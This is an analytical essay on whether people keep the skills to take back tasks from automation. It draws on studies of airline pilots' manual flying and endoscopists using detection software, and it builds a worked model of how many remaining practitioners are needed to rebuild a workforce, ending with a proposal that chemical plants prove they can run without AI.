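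Pilots made few steering errors in any condition. While approaching the airport area, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets with full automation, 11 in the middle condition and 7 on raw data. These differences could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so they had kept their manual control skills with little practice.

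Pilots had the most trouble with partial automation. After abandoning a landing and climbing away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. Based on speed errors earlier in the flight, Casner and colleagues suspected that the autothrottle works badly when a human is flying, or that pilots misunderstand how it behaves then. A test with some automation on can therefore be harder than one with none, so testers should match the conditions people would face.

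The pilots did much worse at navigation. With the flight management computer taken away, they had to find their way with radio beacons and paper charts, as all 16 had learned to do in their first training. None of them now practised it to maintain the skill. Fifteen could tune in a beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But four failed to descend to a height they had just read aloud from the chart, missing it by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. Four didn't set the final course to the runway, three went below the minimum safe height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

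No more than seven of the 16 pilots failed any single navigation task, but 15 of the 16 got something wrong. An examiner who scored each task separately could truthfully report that each task was passed by most pilots, but this would give a false idea of how many could do the whole job.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged behind the true height, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which violently shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. Eight pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the other eight had between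 four and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures at their airline did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The researchers asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking, and the share of thoughts unrelated to the flight accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. One explanation is that pilots who daydream while the computer navigates stop following the route and so lose the ability to follow it. But this is a correlation, and inattentive pilots may have been worse navigators all along.

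The study's 16 pilots were paid volunteers, and pilots who doubt their skills are less likely to volunteer. Even in a random sample, one success in 16 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. The pilots also had no earlier scores for comparison, so nobody knows whether they would have navigated better twenty years before. The missing scores matter most for the airspeed failure, because no cockpit instrument gave a correct speed, and pilots who had never used an autopilot might have set off the stall warning too.

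The lack of earlier scores weakens the claim that automation caused the errors, but it matters much less when judging whether people could take the function back. If a pilot can't navigate without the computer today, she isn't a practitioner, whether she lost the skill or was never good at it. The cause does matter when an airline chooses a remedy or predicts how many practitioners it will have in ten years.

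The results may also be too optimistic about future pilots. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand control depend on thorough early training, which all of these pilots had. Pilots who learn mostly with automation may have less skill to keep.

### How well hand control lasts

Other researchers found weaker hand control than Casner and colleagues did. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested randomly chosen Airbus pilots in Germany. The airline put the test on their work schedules to avoid volunteer bias. The 27 captains flew long-haul routes, had about 15,000 hours of experience, and had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The 30 first officers flew short-haul routes, had about 3,400 hours, and had averaged 16.6 landings.

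Near the end of a long simulated flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to land on raw data, following one radio beam for direction and another for height. The licensing standard allows a deviation of one dot on the display from either beam. Nine of the 57 pilots exceeded that limit: seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%). The captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large as the first officers'.

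Recent practice is a plausible reason, but the captains were also twenty years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft, and had spent their latest simulator sessions more on decisions than on handling. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these causes by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, which let them compare long-haul and short-haul pilots of the same rank. The kind of route predicted performance best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a better predictor than total flying hours or the time since flight school. The two studies may share some pilots, so they shouldn't count as fully independent.

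Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) studied the same relationship in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Ebbatson's 2009 analysis found that flying in the few weeks before a test affected manual control more than total career hours did. Casner and colleagues, citing the 2010 study, describe the loss of skill as rustiness that leads to few errors serious enough to matter in operation.

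Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported a worse result. Thirty pilots at American airlines flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data, without a briefing. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, with 4 meeting the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Average grades ranged from below 2.4 for flying a holding pattern, which pilots rarely or never do on raw data, to 3.2 for take-off.

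| Study | Pilots | How they came to take part | Required standard of hand control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 | Paid volunteers | Within 300 feet, 10 knots and the full scale of the course needle | Few errors of steering, more of speed |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | 57 | Random choice, scheduled by the airline | Within one dot of both beams | 9 pilots (16%) failed |
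| Gillen | 30 | Tested during regular airline training | Grade of 4 out of 5 | Average grade below 4 on every manoeuvre |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different standards. A pilot who strays one and a half dots from the beam fails Haslbeck's test but commits no error in Casner's, because the needle hasn't reached the end of its scale. Casner's pilots flew a large long-haul aircraft, so Haslbeck's findings suggest they should have been rusty, and a stricter standard might have shown it. Volunteering may also explain some of the difference.

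Gillen's averages also don't show how many pilots failed. An average of 3.2 would result if six of the 30 pilots scored 4 and the rest scored 3, or if 12 scored 4, 12 scored 3 and six scored 2. If pilots who scored 4 count as practitioners, the second group would have twice as many.

The findings conflict more directly on whether pilots who land more often fly better by hand. Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of widebody aircraft, who might make two take-offs and landings in 20 hours of flying, and pilots of narrowbody aircraft, who might make 12 to 15. The widebody pilots had more experience in older aircraft, which earlier studies suggested would help them keep their skills. Gillen thinks the narrowbody pilots did just as well because frequent take-offs and landings had improved their flying. That is possible, but a study of only 12 widebody and 18 narrowbody pilots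 could easily have missed a real difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested four times as many pilots, chose them at random, and measured their deviations instead of grading them, so their finding is more reliable.

An airline could therefore use pilots' recent hand-flown landings as an easy way to identify who is likely to be rusty, but not to count practitioners, since 20 of the 27 long-haul captains still met the standard.

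### Thinking skills after time away

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), helps to show which mental skills fade. Researchers ran seven simulated scenarios with 24 pilots of the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320. Eight pilots met the airline requirement for recent flying, eight had last flown six to 12 months before, and eight had last flown one to two years before.

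Knowledge of how the automated systems work and affect one another faded more easily than other knowledge. Collecting information, combining it and estimating from it seemed more vulnerable than predicting, planning or communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year did these things slightly less often. Time away was not the only factor in the loss, and the researchers suggest continual training, including in how to assess one's own skill.

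With eight people in each group, the results suggest skill decay but don't establish its rate. The study compares pilots who still fly with pilots who stopped, so it can't show what automation has done to those who still fly. It is useful when planning to call back former pilots, who may need to relearn the automation as well as how to fly without it.

### What pilots believe and what airlines know

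Asking people whether they can still do the task is much cheaper than testing them, but it can overstate their skill. All 30 of Gillen's pilots agreed that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and an abandoned landing on raw data, 53% of them strongly. A count based on their answers would have included all 30, but their average grades were below the licence standard. More than three quarters also said they often practised their basic instrument skills, although they may have meant steering by hand with the flight director on.

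Gillen concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence. This is mostly fair, though 79% of them agreed that their skills had declined, and a pilot can expect to land the aircraft without expecting to earn a 4. The pilots seem to have known the direction of the change better than its size. Self-ratings may help to decide whom to test first, but they can't replace the test.

Employers may know little more. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (December 2025) described a survey by Sunjoo Advani, who runs an aviation training consultancy, of heads of training and chief pilots at 23 airlines. About 30% of respondents admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. Every European airline surveyed claimed to know, but Advani doubted some of these answers because the airlines relied on monitoring by their safety departments. The survey did not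 test pilots, so it is evidence of what managers know and do, not of pilots' skill.

Advani also reported that 25% to 30% of pilots at one airline outside Europe used the rudder heavily after they switched off the autopilot on approach, and that a senior instructor struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off. One airline and one instructor are weak evidence about pilots in general. The reasons pilots don't practise hand flying are more informative. Some airlines discourage or forbid it with passengers on board. Others allow it, but pilots worry that a small deviation will show up in the flight data the airline monitors and make them look bad.

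That fear also distorts the data. If only confident pilots switch off the autopilot, the records of hand-flown approaches will come mostly from the best pilots, and the airline will overestimate the rest. Inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, according to comments in the survey, so the airline would have the fewest records for the pilots with the most years left to fly.

A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, also found that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and poor at basic hand flying (Massy-Beresford and Broderick, *ICAO Study*). This supports the concern, but "many" is too vague to use in a headcount.

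Regulators have responded with advice. FAA guidance from 2022 suggests extensive hand flying during normal flights, and Halldale quotes its recommendation that automation policies "should not be overly prescriptive". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages airlines to include hand flying in simulator training and, when feasible, on normal flights, but wants them to assess carefully when this is safe, given the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. EASA found that airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

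EASA's recommendations are voluntary and cover how much pilots should practise, not what share of them should pass a test without automation. EASA also advises airlines to use flight data to monitor how precisely pilots fly. This can reveal a trend among pilots who practise, but it can't measure the skill of those who never do.

### Endoscopists before and after the software

Detection among Polish endoscopists fell from 28.4% of colonoscopies to 22.4% in a setting much like a test without automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four clinics in a trial of detection software. Once introduced, the software was on some days and off others, so doctors who were getting used to it still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three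 months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it occurred at all four clinics. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous growths) found per colonoscopy did not change.

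The strongest reason for doubt is that the patients changed. On 1 January 2022, soon after the software arrived, Poland suspended its screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap.

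The results with the software on fit this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, less than the 28.4% they had found unaided before. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the software should have brought them back to at least about their old rate, unless it doesn't help much. A change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered the rates both with and without the software. The difference between the 25.3% with the software and the 22.4% without it could also be due to chance.

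The researchers mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest rates before the software was introduced did have the largest falls. But regression to the mean is a better explanation for the differences between clinics than for the overall drop, since nobody had picked the four clinics for having had an unusually good three months.

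Follow-up studies did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment the rates before and after did not differ significantly.

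Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the software is removed. The Polish study measured doctors on days without software during a period when they often had it, while the Norwegian one averaged about 170 colonoscopies per experienced doctor after the software was gone permanently. If a doctor's detection rate had dropped to 22% for the first 20 of these and then returned to 28%, the average would still be about 27%. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little reason to lose skill, because they detected no more with the software and perhaps never relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much about whether their skill had changed.

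A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single hospital for three years and found no decline in unaided detection after the software arrived. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, and the others stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the software, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data doctors working without the software found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. If so, the overall adenoma rate is a poor measure of whether doctors can still do the important part of the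 job.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. In a reply to letters about that study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating rather than conclusive. The evidence that detection software makes experienced doctors worse is therefore currently weak, but none of these studies covers doctors who have used it for twenty years and rarely worked without it.

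Studies like these also can't identify which individual doctors still meet the standard. The 19 Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each after the software arrived. Over that few, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% would often score anywhere between 13% and 43%. Measuring one doctor's rate to within five percentage points would take about 300 colonoscopies, possibly many months of work. A hospital could instead show every doctor the same recorded examinations, with a known number of adenomas, and count how many each doctor spots. That is faster and removes differences between patients, but it doesn't test whether a doctor steers the camera well enough to bring an adenoma into view.

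### Designing a test

A good test chooses people at random from everyone who holds the job. Suppose 100 pilots work for an airline and 50 could pass. If 30% of those who could pass volunteer for a test but only 10% of the others do, 15 of the 20 volunteers will pass, and the airline will believe that 75 of its pilots are practitioners. If managers instead send the people they worry about, the airline can undercount its practitioners. Random choice also fails if people can decline, so the report should at least list those who refuse as untested. The sample also has to be large enough. If 15 of 20 people pass, the true share could be from about 51% to 91%, while 150 passes out of 200 would narrow the range to about 68% to 81%.

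People should not know in advance what the test will contain. If they do, they will study the old charts the night before, and their scores will overstate how well the organisation could take over at once. Even a surprise in a simulator overstates skill somewhat, because pilots expect things to go wrong there. Gillen's pilots flew without a briefing, and Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warning system. Surprise tests can be ethical if people agree beforehand to an unspecified test and no real passengers or patients depend on the result.

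The test should also include rare failures. If Casner and colleagues had tested only steering, they would have concluded that the pilots were mostly fine. A test of only routine work overestimates how many people could cope alone, since the machine usually handles both routine work and emergencies, while a test of only emergencies underestimates it. The report should therefore give results for both. Testers should vary the failures from year to year, or people will prepare only for the ones they expect.

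Testers should fix the standard before they see any results. Otherwise they can make the same pilots look competent by allowing deviations up to the end of the scale, or incompetent by allowing only one dot. A standard based on how well colleagues perform now is worse, because it falls along with everyone's skill and the test then misses the loss it is meant to find. The standard also has to suit the people and cases being tested. Zhou notes that American endoscopists now have a detection target of 35%, which the Polish doctors as a group missed even before they had the software, but Poland sets no such target and its patients may differ.

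Testing the same people with the automation on also helps, because if someone fails both with and without it, the problem is probably not dependence on the machine. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work without it.

People who fail should take refresher training and a second test. Otherwise the organisation will probably underestimate how many people could do the task again. The second test needs new scenarios of the same difficulty, because people may remember the answers to the old ones. Taking the first test is also practice, so some people may improve without training. To measure what the training adds, the organisation can train a random half of those who failed, retest everyone who failed, and then train the rest. If 15 of 20 trained people and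 6 of 20 untrained people pass the retest, the training accounts for about nine of the 15 passes.

Finally, people must be able to fail without losing their jobs. Otherwise they will avoid the test, prepare specially for it or press the examiner for a pass, which makes the workforce look more skilled than it is. Gillen's data had no names attached, which removes most of the fear of failing but makes retesting the same people impossible. An organisation can instead give each person a code and have an outside examiner keep the list of names and codes. The examiner can then retest the same people after refresher training without their managers learning who failed.

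## Turning the measurements into a threshold

Knowing that 120 people can still do a job is of little use unless you also know how many the job needs and how quickly those 120 could train the rest. A simple model connects these numbers. Its figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning, so an organisation using the model would need to supply its own.

Let N be the number of practitioners a function needs and T the number of competent teachers who remain. Each teacher trains k people at a time, and training takes one cycle, which is the time to competence. At the end of the cycle the trainees become teachers as well, so T people have become T(1 + k). If c is the number of whole cycles that fit into the tolerable recovery time, people can recover the function in time only if

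$$T \ge \frac{N}{(1+k)^c}$$

Suppose the function needs 600 practitioners, a teacher can take two trainees, and training lasts four years. Recovery in four years requires 200 teachers, who together with their 400 trainees make 600. If trainees become teachers once trained, recovery in eight years requires 67 teachers, and recovery in 12 years requires 23. By the same arithmetic, a single teacher could rebuild the workforce in 24 years, but with no teachers, recovery by apprenticeship is impossible.

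Time to competence needs the most careful measurement, because the calculation counts only whole training cycles. If training takes four and a half years instead of four, only one cycle fits into eight years instead of two, and the requirement rises from 67 teachers to 200. In reality some trainees would qualify early, so the change would be smoother. An error of one in k, the number of trainees per teacher, changes the requirement less. With one trainee per teacher instead of two, the eight-year requirement is 150, and with three it is 38.

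### How long people can wait

The tolerable time depends on why people want the function back. If the machine fails overnight and nobody can do without the service, the tolerable time is zero. No training cycle fits into it, so the formula gives 600, and everyone the function needs must already be competent. If the machine still works but has become too expensive, or people have stopped trusting its maker, it can usually keep running while people train. A bank whose COBOL programs nobody can safely change is in between, because it can wait until a new tax rule forces a change but can't choose the date.

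The people who depend on the function, or at least someone who answers to them, should set the limit. An operator that would have to pay for the training has a reason to call a long wait tolerable.

Many functions need two limits, because people want part of the service at once and can wait for the rest. Suppose 150 endoscopists could handle a country's urgent cases, and the country could wait eight years for the full 600. It would need 67 teachers to reach 600 in time but 150 practitioners to handle the urgent cases, so the threshold is 150. Even 150 leaves little margin, because those doctors would be busy with patients. If each doctor had time for only one trainee every four years, the country would have 300 after four years and exactly 600 after eight.

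### Adding ages

Suppose 1,000 people hold the job today, nobody new joins, and everyone retires at 65. If there are equal numbers at every age from 45 to 64, 50 people leave each year, and the trade falls below the threshold of 67 in year 19, when it drops from 100 people to 50. If there are equal numbers at every age from 25 to 64, only 25 leave each year, and the trade doesn't fall below 67 until year 38. Both trades have the same headcount today, but there is twice as long to act in the younger one.

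Both dates are too late, because the people still working when the count nears 67 are about to retire. In year 18 the older trade's last 100 practitioners are 63 or 64. None of them will still be working four years later, when a trainee who started then would qualify.

Counting only teachers who can stay for a whole cycle is more realistic. In year 15 the older trade has 250 practitioners aged 60 to 64, of whom the 100 aged 60 or 61 can finish a training cycle. They train 200 people, who then train 400 more, and the trade reaches 600 after eight years. In year 16, only 50 of the remaining 200 can finish a cycle, and the trade would reach 300. The trade passes the point of no return that year, when it still has 200 practitioners, three times as many as the formula requires. For the younger trade, the point of no return moves from year 38 to year 34.

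This is slightly too strict, since a teacher of 63 could start training someone and then hand them over to a colleague. Retirement dates can also move. If everyone agreed to stay until 67, the older trade would gain two years, and this may be the cheapest way to extend the deadline.

### Adding tested skill

We have assumed so far that everyone who holds the job can do it unaided, which is unlikely if a machine has been doing most of the work. Suppose 40 randomly chosen people are tested and 12 pass. The best estimate is that 30% of the workforce are practitioners, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. In the older trade that means 75 practitioners in year 15 and 60 in year 16, so the number crosses the threshold in year 16 instead of year 19. Given the interval, the crossing could come anywhere from year 13 to year 18. All these dates are earlier if we allow for retirements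 during the recovery.

| Share of job-holders who pass | Year when fewer than 67 practitioners remain | Year when recovery within eight years becomes impossible, allowing for retirements |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 16 |
| 45% | 18 | 13 |
| 30% | 16 | 12 |
| 18% | 13 | 9 |

The dates come sooner if the pass rate keeps falling. If it starts at 30% and drops by one percentage point a year, fewer than 67 practitioners remain in year 13 instead of year 16. Refresher training delays the dates. If half of the people who failed would pass after a few months of retraining, 65% of the workforce could teach almost at once, and the crossing would come in year 18 instead of year 16.

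Multiplying the headcount by a skill-decay curve can't replace the test, because the curve describes how much of the gain from training an average person keeps, while the threshold depends on how many people still meet the standard. If the half-life is a year and 100 people stopped practicing a year ago, the multiplication gives 50 practitioners. But if each of them has kept exactly half of their gain, all 100 pass a standard that requires 40% of it, and none pass a standard that requires 60%.

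The published curves come mostly from recent trainees, so they may not fit long-serving staff. A test pass rate already includes the effect of whatever people have forgotten, so multiplying it by a decay curve counts the same loss twice.

### What the formula leaves out

Some trainees drop out. If only 60% reach the standard, two trainees become 1.2 practitioners on average, and the eight-year requirement rises from 67 teachers to 124. Some practitioners can't or won't teach, so k must be an average that includes them. If half refuse, k falls from 2 to 1 and the requirement rises to 150. If both happen, it rises to 235.

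The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of recruits. Starting from 67 teachers, the trade needs 134 trainees in the first four-year cycle and about 400 in the second. If it can attract only 200 people every four years, it will have about 400 practitioners after eight years and reach 600 only after 12. To reach 600 in eight years, it would have to start with 200 teachers, because recruitment would limit growth to 200 people per cycle.

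Trainees also need real work to practise on. If the machine keeps doing the job during the recovery, someone has to take cases away from it and accept slower or worse results for a while. The US Navy met a similar problem in the 2000s, when it faced several years with no new nuclear submarine to design, for the first time since it began building them. It asked RAND, an American research organisation, how many designers and engineers its shipyards should keep. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of that work, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) acknowledge that the people a yard keeps need work that maintains their skills. These staff could go on improving the existing Virginia class or design submarines that the Navy may never build, but even doing both might not preserve skill as well as designing a new class.

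Related work may be a poor substitute too. According to RAND, both shipyards believed that people who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency in designing new ones. RAND therefore did not count these people as mentors when it estimated how fast a yard could rebuild. It noted that this was a cautious choice because a yard could rotate people between the two kinds of work.

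### Can a group be too small to keep a skill?

In the recovery formula, every trainee ends up as good as the teacher. In an influential anthropological model without that assumption, a group can be too small to keep a difficult skill even if it never runs out of teachers.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) set out to explain why the people of Tasmania had such simple tools when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans recorded a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and eventually disappeared.

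In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. But their results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few of them, through luck or experiment, surpass the person they copied. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. With that curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the group's average. When everyone copies that person, they end up on average α − 0.577β worse than them. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the difference between these two amounts:

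$$\Delta\bar{z} = \beta \ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which gives the critical size of the group:

$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 0.577\right)$$

If α/β is 5, the critical size is about 83, so a group of 300 would improve with each generation and a group of 30 would get worse. Harder skills need larger groups. With a ratio of 8, the critical size is almost 1,700, so a population that shrank from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would start to lose that skill while still improving at the easier one. Henrich argues that this pattern fits Tasmania, where stone tools improved a little as more complicated ones vanished. He estimates that the island had roughly 800 learners, counting only adults of one sex who were young enough to learn new practices.

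Suppose an organisation keeps a small permanent core of 70 practitioners, just above the recovery threshold of 67. Under the model, if α/β is 5, each generation would be slightly less skilled than the one before, even though the headcount stayed at 70.

Henrich's model is disputed. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), Read argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their tasks, and that people more often lose a skill because they change their technology or how they get food than because they have too few experts to imitate. Such a change resembles what happens when a machine takes over a task. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, Read and Andersson add that Henrich's mechanism works only with implausibly high levels of skill.

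In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) challenge the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations, group size has no effect if learners copy a parent or the most common behaviour, and it matters only within a certain range if they copy people at random. Evidence from small societies suggests people learn mainly from their parents. Tasmania doesn't fit the population-size explanation well either, since the bone points Tasmanians stopped making were easier to produce than the baskets and bark canoes they kept making. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation for complex culture, and only two found the predicted link.

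They also argue that a group can make up for losing its most gifted members by practising more. This is probably the most important objection for a modern organisation, because an employer can't easily add experts but can decide how many hours its people practise.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the relevant number is how many people share knowledge with one another, which a census doesn't show. They point to laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. They also say that learners need to copy the best only some of the time. If a proportion p do so and the rest copy their parents, the equation becomes

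$$\Delta\bar{z} = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

and the critical size is the same for any p above zero. But this result requires that people who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying the best person, the critical size would be higher.

I wouldn't use the model to set the threshold. Henrich gives no measured values of α and β for real skills, and an error of one in their ratio changes the critical size by a factor of 2.7. If the true ratio is between 4 and 6, the critical size is between 31 and 227. The model is still a good reason to test whether a small group's best people are as good as their predecessors were, and to keep small groups in contact. If ten hospitals each have eight unaided endoscopists who see the work of doctors at the other hospitals, they have something closer to one group of 80 than ten groups of eight.

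### When to sound the alarm

Fisheries managers also have an uncertain count and a limit they must not cross. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) uses a minimum weight of spawning fish, below which a stock probably can't replenish itself properly. Managers can set a buffer above that limit, which should be larger when the count is more uncertain. *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary*, guidelines from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), judges a fishing plan by the probability that the stock is below its limit. The usual maximum is 5%.

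The same reasoning applies to the older trade, where 12 of 40 people passed the test. At the low end of the confidence interval, recovery within eight years becomes impossible in year 9. If the trade needs two years to find money and recruits, and testing every two years can leave a problem unnoticed for up to two more, the alarm has to sound in year 5. In that year, 750 people still hold the job, more than the 600 the function needs, but probably only about 225 can do it unaided. Managers may find an alarm hard to believe then, so it helps to agree on the threshold in advance.

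Testing more people reduces the buffer. If 120 of 400 people pass, the estimate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to about 26% to 35%. The earliest plausible date for losing the function moves from year 9 to year 11, and the alarm can be set as late as year 7. An employer can compare the price of 360 extra tests with the value of two years' delay.

Ages can come from the payroll every year at almost no cost. Tests are more expensive, and testing every five years may be enough while the threshold is thirty years away. Tests should become more frequent as the threshold approaches, and the interval between them must always be shorter than the time left to act after the alarm. A new test is also worthwhile whenever the machine takes over another part of the task or a training school closes. Small samples save money but track change poorly. With 40 people, a fall in the pass rate from 30%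 to 25% means 10 passes instead of 12, which can't be distinguished from luck.

### What the two mistakes cost

A false alarm wastes money on training that turns out to be unnecessary, while a missed alarm loses the function. If acting costs A whether or not it was necessary, and failing to act costs L when the function is about to become unrecoverable, then acting is worthwhile when the probability that the function is about to become unrecoverable exceeds A/L. With a training programme of £10 million and a loss of £200 million, an organisation should act when that probability exceeds 5%.

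An organisation that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. At a probability of 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms will be unnecessary. People who trained for work that doesn't exist will warn others off, and managers who have heard several false alarms may ignore a real one. COBOL may already have this problem after so many years of warnings. The estimate of A should include these effects as well as the training budget.

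The estimate of L also has to be honest. For quill pens it is close to zero, so no alarm is needed. If someone treats a loss as infinitely bad, the rule justifies spending any amount on the smallest risk and no longer helps choose between functions.

RAND's submarine study is a rare attempt to put figures on this choice. It simulated the workforce of designers and engineers by age, experience and type of skill, using shipyard data on hiring, departures and costs. The main scenario assumed that work on the next submarine would start in 2014 and take 15 years. If the shipyard Electric Boat let its workforce shrink and then rebuilt it, the design would take about three years longer. Keeping about 800 people through the gap would avoid the delay and cost about 10% less overall. The other yard, Newport News, would do best by keeping about 1,050 people, which would save 36%. Schank and colleagues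 say these headcounts include the people needed for the remaining work and would change by a few hundred if the start date or the amount of work changed.

By these figures, keeping people can be cheaper than rebuilding, even without considering permanent loss. RAND assumed that the yards could rebuild however few people they had left, so its model can't identify a point of no return and probably understates the case for keeping people. But RAND also assumed that the Navy would order another submarine, and an organisation that may never want its function back has less to gain from keeping people.

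Britain let its designers disperse in the gap between two submarine classes. By 2005 the second class was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget, and RAND attributed this partly to the loss of designers. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, advised the government to keep a core of designers through quiet periods.

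### Is any number arbitrary?

A sceptic could say that 67 is no better than a guess. The table shows how many teachers the formula requires under different values of two easily disputed inputs, for a function that needs 600 practitioners and takes four years to train for.

| Trainees per teacher | Recovery in 4 years | Recovery in 8 years | Recovery in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 75 |
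| 2 | 200 | 67 | 23 |
| 3 | 150 | 38 | 10 |

People can choose a threshold that suits their own interests, such as 10 practitioners if they want to spend nothing or 300 if they run a training college. The Red List's rough guide of five and a hundred practitioners has a similar weakness, because it leaves out how long anyone can wait.

I think the sceptic is right about a single number announced on its own, but the calculation also works in reverse. Starting from 120 competent people, the trade could reach 600 in 12 years if each teacher takes one trainee, or in eight years if each takes two or three, before allowing for retirements. Other people can check this estimate by looking up how long trainees have taken to qualify and how many each teacher has managed. Whether 12 years is acceptable remains a value judgement, but patients or customers can form a sensible opinion about it, which they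 can't do about the number 67.

The disputed inputs often don't change the answer. With 400 competent people, the trade recovers in four years in every row of the table, and with five people it needs between 16 and 28 years. If those who need the function can wait ten years, it can be taken back in time in the first case but not in the second. With 120 people, the answer depends on whether each teacher can manage two trainees, so the organisation should measure that next. For some functions, the data will be so poor that the range is too wide to support a decision, and the organisation should then report that nobody knows whether the function can be taken back.

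### Proving that people can still take over

The recovery formula covers the years after a decision to take a function back. It doesn't show that the current staff could run it tomorrow. One published proposal, for chemical plants that use AI to adjust equipment and sort alarms, would make this ability a requirement that inspectors can test. A plant would have to run for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed error limits.

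The proposal suggests that a plant record how long its operators take to bring a unit under safe manual control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes, and how many errors they make without the AI. The plant would also track what share of the staff have taken part in a drill with the AI off and how often people overrule the AI's recommendations. It would decide in advance what triggers a switch to manual control, such as corrupted sensor data or an operator's sense that something is wrong. The operator at the console could then switch the AI off, or limit it to giving advice, without asking anyone. After a failure, the AI would at first only give advice while people ran the unit and managers compared its advice with what the operators did.

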